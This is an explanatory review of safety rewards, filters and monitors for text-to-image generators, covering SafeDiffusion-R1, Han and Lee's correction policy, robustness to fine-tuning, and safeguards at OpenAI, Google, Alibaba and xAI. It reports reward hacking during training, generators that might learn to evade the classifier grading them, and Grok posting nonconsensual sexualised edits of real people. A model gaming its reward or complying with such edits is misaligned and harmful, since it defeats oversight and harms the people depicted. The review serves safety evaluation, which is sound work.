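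Safety training also needs prompts that often lead to unsafe images, because GRPO learns only from differences within a group. If 1 per cent of the images for harmless prompts are unsafe, only about 15 per cent of groups of 16 will contain an unsafe one. In the other groups, the penalty is almost the same for every image. Developers therefore include prompts that ask for nudity or violence, and mix in ordinary ones so that the generator keeps its other abilities.

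### Early tests

Clark and colleagues tried a safety reward in 2023 as one of many uses for DRaFT. Before training, the prompt "swimsuit" produced people wearing swimsuits. Afterwards it produced swimsuits laid flat with nobody in them. The reward had made the images safer partly by removing the people. Both kinds of image match the prompt, so a test of prompt fidelity could easily miss this change.

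In the same year, Yang, Tao and colleagues introduced D3PO in *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*. They had people label generated images as safe or unsafe and trained the generator directly on those labels. Using human labels avoids a classifier's blind spots, but people have to look at many unsafe images.

When Wu, Huang and Wei left out VisionPrefer's harmlessness ratings, the tuned generator produced more unsafe images. The ratings had this effect even though they made up only a quarter of each image's average. *ShieldDiff* (2024) used a reward closer to the formula above, combining a nudity penalty with a CLIP score for matching the prompt.

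### Steering the reward

SafeDiffusion-R1 computes its safety score with HPSv2's text and image encoders instead of an NSFW classifier. It scales the encoders' outputs to length 1. Kumar and colleagues encoded five safe descriptions, such as "a wholesome, PG-rated photo", and three unsafe ones, such as "pornographic material". They subtracted the average unsafe encoding from the average safe one and rescaled the result to length 1 to get a direction $v$ that points from unsafe text towards safe text.

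If the encoding $z_c$ of a prompt points away from $v$, the method treats the prompt as unsafe and shifts its encoding:

$$z_c' = \frac{z_c + \alpha v}{\|z_c + \alpha v\|}$$

The reward measures how closely the image's encoding $z_x$ matches this shifted encoding. The generator still receives the original prompt. If the prompt asks for a naked woman on a beach, the generator gets a higher reward for a picture that also fits the safe descriptions.

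The denominator is the same for every image made from one prompt, so it cancels when GRPO compares the images and divides by their standard deviation. What decides the comparison is

$$z_x \cdot z_c + \alpha\,(z_x \cdot v)$$

This is another weighted sum of fidelity and safety. The fidelity term still favours the explicit image, so the method works only when the safety term outweighs it. Suppose an explicit image scores 0.30 for fidelity and −0.10 for safety, while a clothed one scores 0.26 and 0.02. If the safety score is multiplied by $\alpha = 0.5$, the clothed image has the higher total, 0.27 against 0.25. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the explicit image does, 0.275 against 0.265. Kumar and colleagues compared nudity rates at several values of $\alpha$ and chose 0.5.

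The training used Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 16 images per prompt, a KL penalty and LoRA. About 1,900 of the prompts described nudity, and more than 7,100 specified particular objects, counts, colours and positions, much like the prompts in GenEval.

On I2P's prompts, NudeNet detected 646 exposed body parts in the original model's images and 31 in the tuned model's. More than half of the 646 were feet, bellies and armpits. The number of exposed breasts, genitals and buttocks fell from 304 to 4.

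Accuracy on GenEval rose from 42.1 to 47.8 per cent. Much of that gain probably came from training on prompts similar to GenEval's, since a version trained only on the nudity prompts reached 44.1 per cent. That version still scored slightly higher than the original model, so the safety training itself didn't reduce accuracy on this test.

Simpler rewards worked less well than the steering reward, which lowered the average NudeNet score on nudity prompts to 0.002. A reward that favoured matches to ordinary prompts and penalised matches to descriptions of nudity left the score at 0.246. Adding a fixed 5-point penalty whenever LLaVA, a vision-language model, classified an image as matching such a description lowered it to 0.151. Kumar and colleagues say this all-or-nothing penalty made training less stable because it sometimes applied to safe borderline images.

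### Correcting an image as it forms

*Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, by Eungyeol Han and Jong-Seok Lee of Yonsei University in South Korea, trains a small network, called a policy, to correct the denoising steps when an image seems likely to turn out unsafe. The generator itself is left unchanged. The policy has about 0.8 million weights, compared with about 860 million in Stable Diffusion 1.4's denoising network.

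For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the system checks the image every five steps of a 50-step run. It estimates the finished image from the current noisy one, and a second small network, the probe, scores how unsafe that estimate looks. The policy receives this score along with summary statistics of the noisy image, and it remembers earlier checks. It then chooses a strength $a_t$ between 0 and 1 and changes the generator's noise prediction $\epsilon_t$ to

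$$\tilde\epsilon_t = \epsilon_t - 3\,a_t\,d_t$$

To find the direction $d_t$, the system runs the generator again with a prompt that names unsafe content. It keeps only the parts where the user's prompt and the unsafe prompt change the prediction in the same direction, and limits each part to the smaller change. The correction is therefore small when the two prompts have little in common.

The probe learned to predict a weighted average of two detectors' scores, with NudeNet weighted at 40 per cent and OpenAI's moderation service at 60 per cent. It works on the compressed image, so the system doesn't have to decode the image and call an outside service at every check.

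At each check, the policy earns a reward for lowering the probe's score. It pays a small cost for making strong corrections and for moving the image far from where it was heading. The finished image $x_0$ then earns

$$A(x_0) + 0.5\,S(x_0,c) - U(x_0)$$

where $A$ is an aesthetic score, $S$ is a CLIP score for matching the prompt, and $U$ is the detectors' unsafe score, from 0 to 1. If the aesthetic score keeps its usual scale of 1 to 10, a single extra point for beauty would cancel the whole penalty for an unsafe image.

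The rewards at each check seem to provide most of the safety benefit. Without them, 31 per cent of images for unsafe prompts were unsafe, compared with 19 per cent for the full system. Without the reward for the finished image, the rate was 22 per cent, but FID rose from 15.8 to 18.4.

How often the system checks also matters. Checking every fifth step left 21 per cent of images unsafe, and checking every sixth step left 34 per cent. Checking at every step lowered the rate to 17 per cent but increased the generation time from about 2 seconds to 4.4.

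### Whether the classifier grades its own work

A generator can learn to make nudity that the classifier used in training doesn't detect, so a different classifier should grade the results. Han and Lee used the same detectors for the reward and for their main results, so they also graded the images with a different classifier, Q16.

The table shows the percentage of images judged unsafe for 647 I2P prompts that weren't used to train the policy. SAFREE is an earlier safety method that needs no training.

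| Generator | Grader | No protection | SAFREE | Han and Lee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Training detectors | 41% | 21% | 21% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Q16 | 43% | 23% | 20% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Training detectors | 42% | 20% | 19% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Q16 | 44% | 22% | 18% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Training detectors | 44% | 23% | 23% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Q16 | 45% | 22% | 22% |

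The improvement is about as large when measured with Q16, so the policy doesn't seem to have merely learned to exploit the detectors it was trained with. But the policy does little better than SAFREE on these prompts, and about a fifth of its images are still unsafe. Its advantage is generally clearer on deliberately disguised prompts.

Kumar and colleagues trained with HPSv2 and graded with NudeNet and Q16. NudeNet is the more independent grader, because Q16 and HPSv2 are both built on CLIP and may share some of its mistakes.

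Neither paper reports having people grade the finished images for safety. *SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for safety methods, compared the majority verdict of three people on 250 images with the combined verdict of NudeNet and LLaVA-Guard, a vision-language model trained to judge safety. The automatic graders flagged 10 per cent of the safe images and missed 11 per cent of the unsafe ones. Errors of that size matter little when the unsafe rate falls by half, but they could easily account for a gap of one or two points between methods.

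### Which harms the reward covers

Kumar and colleagues report that training mainly on nudity prompts also reduced other kinds of harm. The table shows the percentage of I2P images that Q16 classified as inappropriate. The last column is for a version of the reward that used unsafe descriptions but no safe ones.

| Harm | Original model | Safe and unsafe descriptions | Unsafe descriptions only |
|---|---|---|---|
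| Sexual content | 60.2% | 11.6% | 27.2% |
| Shocking content | 59.5% | 14.6% | 26.2% |
| Self-harm | 47.9% | 15.9% | 36.8% |
| Violence | 46.3% | 17.3% | 32.0% |
| Hate | 44.2% | 16.0% | 30.7% |
| Illegal activity | 40.0% | 26.0% | 40.4% |
| Harassment | 37.5% | 25.1% | 39.6% |
| Overall | 48.9% | 18.1% | 33.4% |

The falls in the middle column are large, but the reward directly discouraged violence as well as nudity, even though the training prompts didn't describe violence. Two of the five safe descriptions were "a non-violent, non-sexual image" and "an image with no nudity, no gore, no weapons".

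Without the safe descriptions, violence still fell by 14 points, so some of the benefit seems to carry over from nudity to violence. But harassment and illegal activity didn't improve. Kumar and colleagues say that penalising unsafe images without describing safe ones is too restrictive to generalise well. A simpler explanation for much of the difference is that the safe descriptions named some of the other harms.

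The paper's abstract gives an overall rate of 18.07 per cent and 15 detections of nudity, but these figures come from different models. The model with the 18.07 per cent rate had 31 detections, and the model with 15 detections had an overall rate of 33.4 per cent.

Han and Lee trained on 200 prompts from each of I2P's seven categories, and the unsafe rate fell in all seven. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the rates ranged from 33 to 54 per cent before training and from 15 to 23 per cent after. They acknowledge that the probe can't reliably recognise harms its two detectors miss, and that correcting along one direction at a time may not be enough when a prompt combines several kinds of harm.

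### What harmless images lose

A safety method can damage harmless images in ways that the usual tests don't detect. Most papers check these images with FID and with CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt overall. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compares these measures with TIFA, a test with 4,081 prompts and 25,829 specific questions about things such as the objects, colours, counts and positions in each image. A vision-language model answers the questions from the image.

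The table shows some of their results for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The last column gives the percentage of unsafe images, averaged over five sets of prompts chosen or written to produce such images.

| Method | FID (lower is better) | CLIPScore | TIFA | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2 | 26.5 | 76.3 | 67.6% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 21.9 | 25.5 | 73.9 | 59.8% |
| RECE | 17.5 | 26.0 | 74.8 | 18.1% |
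| DES | 16.2 | 25.5 | 71.6 | 1.0% |
| AdvUnlearn | 20.7 | 23.9 | 63.1 | 0.4% |
| Yousaf and colleagues' method | 15.9 | 26.4 | 75.4 | 1.2% |

DES changes the text encoder so that unsafe prompts get encodings similar to those of safe ones. It improved image quality as measured by FID, and its CLIPScore fell by only a point. But its TIFA score fell by almost 5 points, and on questions about food it fell from 84.1 to 71.1, even though DES wasn't meant to affect images of food.

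Yousaf and colleagues trace the loss to the text encoder. In a normal encoder, "three golden retrievers" is close to "two golden retrievers" and far from "a cat". Safety training can push all the encodings closer together and change which prompts are neighbours. The researchers measure how spread out the encodings $z_i$ of $B$ harmless prompts are by their average squared distance from the mean $\bar z$:

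$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \|z_i - \bar z\|^2$$

After DES, the spread fell to 80 per cent of its original value overall and to 68 per cent for food prompts. TIFA accuracy fell more in categories where the spread shrank more (the correlation between the remaining spread and the accuracy loss was −0.86).

Their remedy adds two terms to DES's training loss. One penalises the encoder if the spread falls below its original value, and the other preserves the similarities between neighbouring prompts. These terms brought TIFA back to 75.4 and the food score to 83.5, while the unsafe rate stayed close to that of DES. The improvement supports their explanation because it came from changing the properties they had blamed.

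Of the methods tested, only AlignGuard trains on rewards or preferences, using DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe images. It lowered TIFA from 79.1 to 75.9 on Stable Diffusion 2.1, so training on preferences doesn't avoid the problem. The remedy works only for methods that change the text encoder, so it doesn't apply to SafeDiffusion-R1, which changes the denoising network.

SafeDiffusion-R1 has the opposite pattern to DES. Its GenEval accuracy improved, but its FID on everyday captions rose from 37.4 to 52.3. Kumar and colleagues attribute the rise to training on generated images, and say FID measures a change in the overall distribution of images more than a loss of quality. That may be right, but a generator that had started leaving people out could also have a higher FID, because everyday photographs often include people.

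Neither Kumar and colleagues nor Han and Lee report how often people disappear from harmless images. Han and Lee use FID, CLIPScore and a measure of visual difference, none of which would reliably detect this. A direct test would be to generate images for prompts such as "swimsuit" or "a family at the beach" before and after training, and count the people in them. Women and men should be counted separately, because training on a classifier that flags women's bodies more readily than men's could make the generator cover women up or leave them out more often.

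### Safety lost in later training

People often fine-tune a released generator on their own pictures, for example to teach it a style. Alam and colleagues tested whether generators that had been made safer stay that way after fine-tuning on harmless pictures. They fine-tuned 11 versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, each made safer by a different method, on data such as 5,000 captioned everyday photographs. They compared how often each version produced harmful images before and after.

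The table shows five of the methods. The published formula for robustness gives 0.5 when nothing changes, which makes individual values hard to interpret, so the scores are best read as a ranking.

| Method | Safety before | Robustness, all weights tuned | Robustness, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 0.938 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| UCE | 0.926 | 0.942 | 0.819 |
| ESD | 0.936 | 0.684 | 0.950 |
| STEREO | 0.992 | 0.383 | 0.923 |
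| AdvUnlearn | 0.894 | 0.159 | 0.087 |

A model's safety at release was a poor predictor of its safety after fine-tuning. STEREO started out safer than RECE, but its safety deteriorated much more when all the weights were fine-tuned. For nine of the 11 methods, fine-tuning on captions in Arabic, Spanish, French and Hindi damaged safety more, on average, than fine-tuning on English captions. Alam and colleagues found similar weaknesses in the newer generators they tested, including Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.

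A developer who checked only FID and prompt alignment could easily overlook the damage. After fine-tuning, FID improved for all 11 models, and prompt alignment did not worsen for any of them.

Repeating the original safety training afterwards restored 86 per cent of the earlier safety level for RECE, 81 per cent for ESD and 60 per cent for a weaker method called FMN. Alam and colleagues call this result preliminary, but it suggests that it is sensible to test safety again after every round of fine-tuning and repeat the safety training if necessary.

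None of the 11 methods trains on a reward, so SPQR doesn't show how long a safety reward's effects last. SafeDiffusion-R1 changes the generator by adding matrices that have less than 0.3 per cent as many weights as the denoising network, and later training could plausibly undo such a small change. Training on a preference reward is also fine-tuning, so a developer who trained for safety first and on PickScore afterwards might lose much of the safety. This is a reason to keep the safety reward in place throughout training.

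Han and Lee's policy is separate from the generator, so fine-tuning the generator wouldn't alter it. But the probe was trained on the original generator's images and might misjudge those of a fine-tuned one. The policy's own changes to the images were smaller, and they lowered the probe's chance of scoring an unsafe example above a safe one only from 96 to 94 per cent.

### Whose standard the reward applies

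Every safety reward depends on someone's decision about what counts as unsafe. In *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025) argue that a single standard is too strict for some users and too loose for others. A medical teacher may need accurate pictures of anatomy that a general filter would block, while a parent may want stricter limits.

They divide harmful content into ten categories. In seven, whether to suppress the content depends on the user: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexuality, shocking content and propaganda. The other three are illegal content, intellectual property infringement and political content, which they say the system should suppress for everyone.

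Lei and colleagues had no dataset of real people's safety preferences, so they simulated 1,000 users. They gave each user an age, gender, religion and state of mental and physical health, and had GPT-4.1-mini infer which categories of harmful content that person would ban or allow. For each harmful prompt, they made one harmful image and one safe version. They labeled the safe image as preferred if the simulated user banned the prompt's category, and the harmful image as preferred if the user allowed it.

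They then used a form of DPO to train an added network that takes the user's profile and the prompt as inputs. The network makes generation about 6 per cent slower. They report that strict profiles suppressed harmful content better than methods with one fixed standard, and that permissive profiles gave better-looking images.

The method handles different standards with one generator, but those standards are a language model's guesses. Its guesses about what a religious person or someone with depression wants to see may be little more than stereotypes. Human annotators largely agreed with the simulated preferences (a kappa of 0.83), so the guesses seem reasonable to other people, but real users with those characteristics might choose differently. Asking users directly what they want to see would be more reliable and would avoid collecting information about their religion or health.

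The training also rewards the generator for following harmful prompts when the profile is permissive. Protection therefore depends on giving each person the right profile, so a child using a parent's account would get the parent's limits.

Dividing harms into personal and universal is a policy choice. Under this division, an adult can choose to see images of self-harm but the system should suppress political images for everyone, though many people would want the reverse.

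## Where deployed image generators place their safeguards

Companies that sell image generation describe their safeguards mostly as filters and refusals around the generator, not as rewards used in training. Their documents omit a lot, so some companies may train on a safety reward without disclosing it. But Alibaba has described the rewards used to train Qwen-Image-2.0 in some detail, and none of them concerns safety.

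### The rewards behind Qwen-Image-2.0

Alibaba trained one copy of the model to make new images and another to edit existing ones, then trained a single model to imitate both.

| Reward | Task | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | New images | The right objects, counts, attributes, positions and actions |
| Aesthetics | New images | Good composition, lighting and texture |
| Portrait | New images | Attractive faces, realistic skin and hair, correct anatomy |
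| Instruction following | Edits | Making the requested change |
| Consistency | Edits | Leaving everything else alone, especially faces |

Most of these scores come from vision-language models trained on people's ratings of single images. The model gives a probability $p(s)$ to each score $s$ from 1 to 5, and the reward is the average, $\sum_s s\,p(s)$. If it gives a probability of 70 per cent to a 4 and 30 per cent to a 5, the reward is 4.3. Xu and colleagues also tried training a reward model on comparisons, but the generator made better-looking images when the reward model was trained on single-image ratings. Such ratings can show that two images are both bad, but GRPO discards that information when it compares images within each group.

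The alignment reward gives a low score to any image with the wrong objects or counts, even if everything else is right. A developer could also give a low score to any image containing nudity. But the final reward is a weighted sum, so a high score for beauty could still offset the low one.

The weights also depend on the type of prompt. The portrait reward gets more weight for portraits, so facial attractiveness counts most when someone asks for a picture of a person. Preference rewards already tend to favour attractive faces by accident, but here the developer deliberately rewarded them. The benchmark results cover quality, aesthetics, alignment, realism and creativity, but not whether the range of faces narrowed.

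Xu and colleagues ran into reward hacking. When they trained on all 40 denoising steps, the images deteriorated within a few iterations, so they switched to a subset of steps, mostly the early, noisy ones that set the layout. Kim and Cho had avoided blank images by dropping the early steps, so the right choice of steps seems to depend on the reward.

When Alibaba used classifier-free guidance in both image generation and the weight updates, the images eventually became incoherent. Without guidance, the reward kept rising, but the model lost the ability to reproduce artistic styles and celebrities' likenesses. Alibaba therefore used guidance only to generate the images. It also adjusted the reward weights during training so that no single reward dominated, according to the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report*.

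All of these measures protect the quality of the images. The main safety measure in the two documents is the "not safe for work" filter on the first batch of training images. Alibaba doesn't list that filter again for later stages, which add synthetic images and pairs for learning edits, but it does reapply earlier filters more strictly before the final fine-tuning. Friedrich and colleagues found that data filtering helps only partly, since their cleanest model still made unsafe images. Alibaba may well have other filters in its public service that these documents don't describe.

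### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI filters the training data for its image generator. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the checks it then runs on each request. First, a language model assesses whether the request violates policy. A second model, the monitor, then examines the text and any uploaded pictures, and later the finished image. If the monitor finds a violation at either point, the user gets no image.

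OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), for the previous version, shows how much each check contributes. OpenAI generated images from prompts designed to break its rules, and an automatic grader judged each image ten times. In "thinking" mode, a reasoning model plans the image first.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that violated policy | 22.0% | 6.7% |
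| Violations caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Violations caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Violations caught by either | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed violations, as a share of all images | 0.9% | 0.8% |

In standard mode, the image check missed 87 violating images, and the prompt check caught 60 of them (69 per cent). This is slightly below the prompt check's overall rate of 77 per cent, so the two checks have some weaknesses in common, but they still work much better together.

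The last row is the share of violating images made multiplied by the share missed. Thinking mode made less than a third as many violating images because OpenAI had trained the model to turn harmful requests into harmless pictures. But the final rate hardly changed, because the share of violations that the checks missed was about three times as large. Presumably the training removed mostly the obvious cases. This is safety training in a commercial product, but OpenAI describes it as training the thinking model and doesn't mention a safety reward for images.

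For Images 2.5, OpenAI reports the outcome of each test prompt. These are the results for Sunburst, one of its two versions.

| Type of prompt | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |
| All categories | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |

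For sexual prompts, safety depends almost entirely on blocking. The figures don't measure how often the generator would have made a sexual image, since some blocks may happen before it runs.

The rates of unsafe images are too imprecise for fine comparisons. Images 2.0 had a rate of 1.64 per cent on this test, and OpenAI says the improvement to 1.09 per cent isn't statistically significant. The percentages for sexual prompts fit a test of 193 prompts. If so, Sunburst's rate of 0.52 per cent would be one image, and Images 2.0's rate of 2.07 per cent would be four. The rate also depends a lot on the test, since Images 2.0 had a rate of 0.9 per cent in its own card.

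Neither card gives the share of harmless requests that the checks block. People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products, according to *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the next version. At that scale, wrongly blocking one harmless request in a thousand would stop roughly 4 million requests a week.

### Google and Black Forest Labs

Google DeepMind lists similar measures for Nano Banana Pro, the image model it released in November 2025. The company filters and labels training data, has testers try to provoke harmful images, and evaluates content safety, child safety and representation. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* adds that the filtering covers pornography, violent content and child sexual abuse material.

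Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports a change of −10.4 per cent in unjustified refusals from an earlier model, but the figure is for text answers and isn't a refusal rate. Developers have complained about the image filter. In *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, a thread on Google's forum, one developer wrote that the filter blocked ordinary sleepwear. Such a complaint shows that these errors happen, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do.

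An outside test found many more unsafe images than OpenAI reports for its own products. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) covers seven models, including Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. On the T2ISafety benchmark, 52 per cent of Nano Banana Pro's results and 40 per cent of Seedream's were safe. The prompts and graders differ from OpenAI's, so these figures don't show that Google's safeguards are worse.

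The two models also fail differently. According to *A Safety Report*, Nano Banana Pro tends to soften a harmful prompt and draw something milder. Seedream either blocks the request or lets it through, and what gets through is often highly toxic. A system that relies on blocking has little other protection when the block fails.

Black Forest Labs publishes the weights of FLUX.2-dev, so its safeguards have to work partly inside the model. The model card describes filtering the training data for sexual content and known child abuse material, and then several rounds of fine-tuning to suppress abusive uses such as fake intimate images of real people. The company also supplies input and output filters, and its licence requires users to run filters or review images by hand.

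### What each layer can catch

| Safeguard | Can catch | Typically misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data filter | Content the model must see in order to draw | Harm assembled from harmless parts |
| Prompt check | Open requests for forbidden content | A nude that nobody requested |
| Output check | Visible nudity or gore, requested or not | Harm that depends on consent or truth |
| Account monitoring | Repeated misuse | A first offence |
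| Watermark | Nothing in advance, but helps trace an image | Harm done before anyone checks |

When a generator makes a nude that nobody requested, only a safeguard that checks the image itself can block it. If the image is blocked, the user may get an error message instead of the picture they asked for.

Prompt rewriting creates another gap, because a check on the user's original words misses anything the rewriter adds. Alibaba trained Qwen-Image-2.0's rewriter with GRPO, scoring its prompts partly by how attractive the resulting images were. A rewriter trained this way could learn to add glamorous details to a plain request, so it makes sense to check the rewritten prompt as well.

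Output checks assess one picture at a time, so they can't correct a skewed distribution of faces, and a biased check can add to the skew. Suppose half the pictures show women and half show men, and the check wrongly blocks 10 per cent of the pictures of women but 2 per cent of the pictures of men. Women then appear in 48 per cent of the pictures users see.

Developers can change the distribution of generated images by rewriting prompts or retraining the generator, but this can produce images that don't match the prompt. Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people in February 2024 after Gemini drew racially diverse German soldiers for prompts about 1943. Google said it had tuned the system to show a range of people and had failed to account for prompts where that was clearly wrong.

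Child abuse imagery needs separate tools. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* describes matching uploads against digital fingerprints of known abuse images. Matching detects copies very reliably but can't recognise a newly generated picture, so the company also runs a classifier from Thorn, a child-protection organisation, on uploads. Fewer than five such classifiers are on sale, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, and their makers have little incentive to publish rigorous tests. Companies that buy the same classifier also miss the same kinds of images.

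### When anyone can download the weights

Most of these safeguards are separate programs, and someone who runs a downloaded generator can leave them out. For example, CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* describes Stable Diffusion's nudity checker as a separate model built on CLIP. Developers can also add OpenAI's free moderation service, which OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) presents as a tool for protecting their users. Someone who wants to make abusive images won't use such tools, although a careful developer will.

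The remaining safeguards are those the developer built into the weights through data filtering and safety training, and later fine-tuning can weaken them too. For example, the Arena researchers tuned FLUX.2-dev without a safety reward, which could have eroded Black Forest Labs' safety training without affecting their results.

A company that runs its own service can also suspend accounts and retrain its filters when users get around them. Black Forest Labs can't do either for a copy of its model on someone else's computer. Safety training, including safety rewards, therefore matters more for published weights than for a service with several working checks.

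### Grok and images that users asked for

Outer safeguards also fail when a company doesn't apply them. In late December 2025, Elon Musk's social network X let users edit posted pictures with Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI. Many users told Grok to put women in bikinis or remove their clothes, and it posted the results publicly. On 2 January 2026, Reuters counted 102 requests in ten minutes to put people in bikinis and found that Grok fully complied with at least 21.

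The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images and didn't examine the prompts, so it couldn't tell how many of the people shown had consented.

X restricted image generation through Grok's public account to paying subscribers on 9 January. Five days later, it said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. In early February, Reuters reported that its journalists still got sexualised images from the Grok chatbot in most of their attempts, even after telling it that the subjects didn't consent.

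None of this shows that reward training caused the harm. Training with PickScore can make a model produce nudity that nobody requested, whereas Grok's users requested these images and the safeguards let them through. X's first remedies changed who could use the tool and for what, which suggests that the main failure was in the rules around the model. Rewards for following editing instructions and preserving faces, like Alibaba's, could make a generator better at this kind of abuse, but that isn't evidence that xAI used them.

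The harm came from altering a real person's photograph without permission. A nudity classifier wouldn't have been enough to catch this, because a picture of a woman in a bikini is usually acceptable. A check has to consider the uploaded photograph together with the instruction, as OpenAI says its own system does.

Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January. The European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act on 26 January to examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks before it introduced Grok's features in the EU. Data-protection regulators in Britain and Ireland opened inquiries in February.
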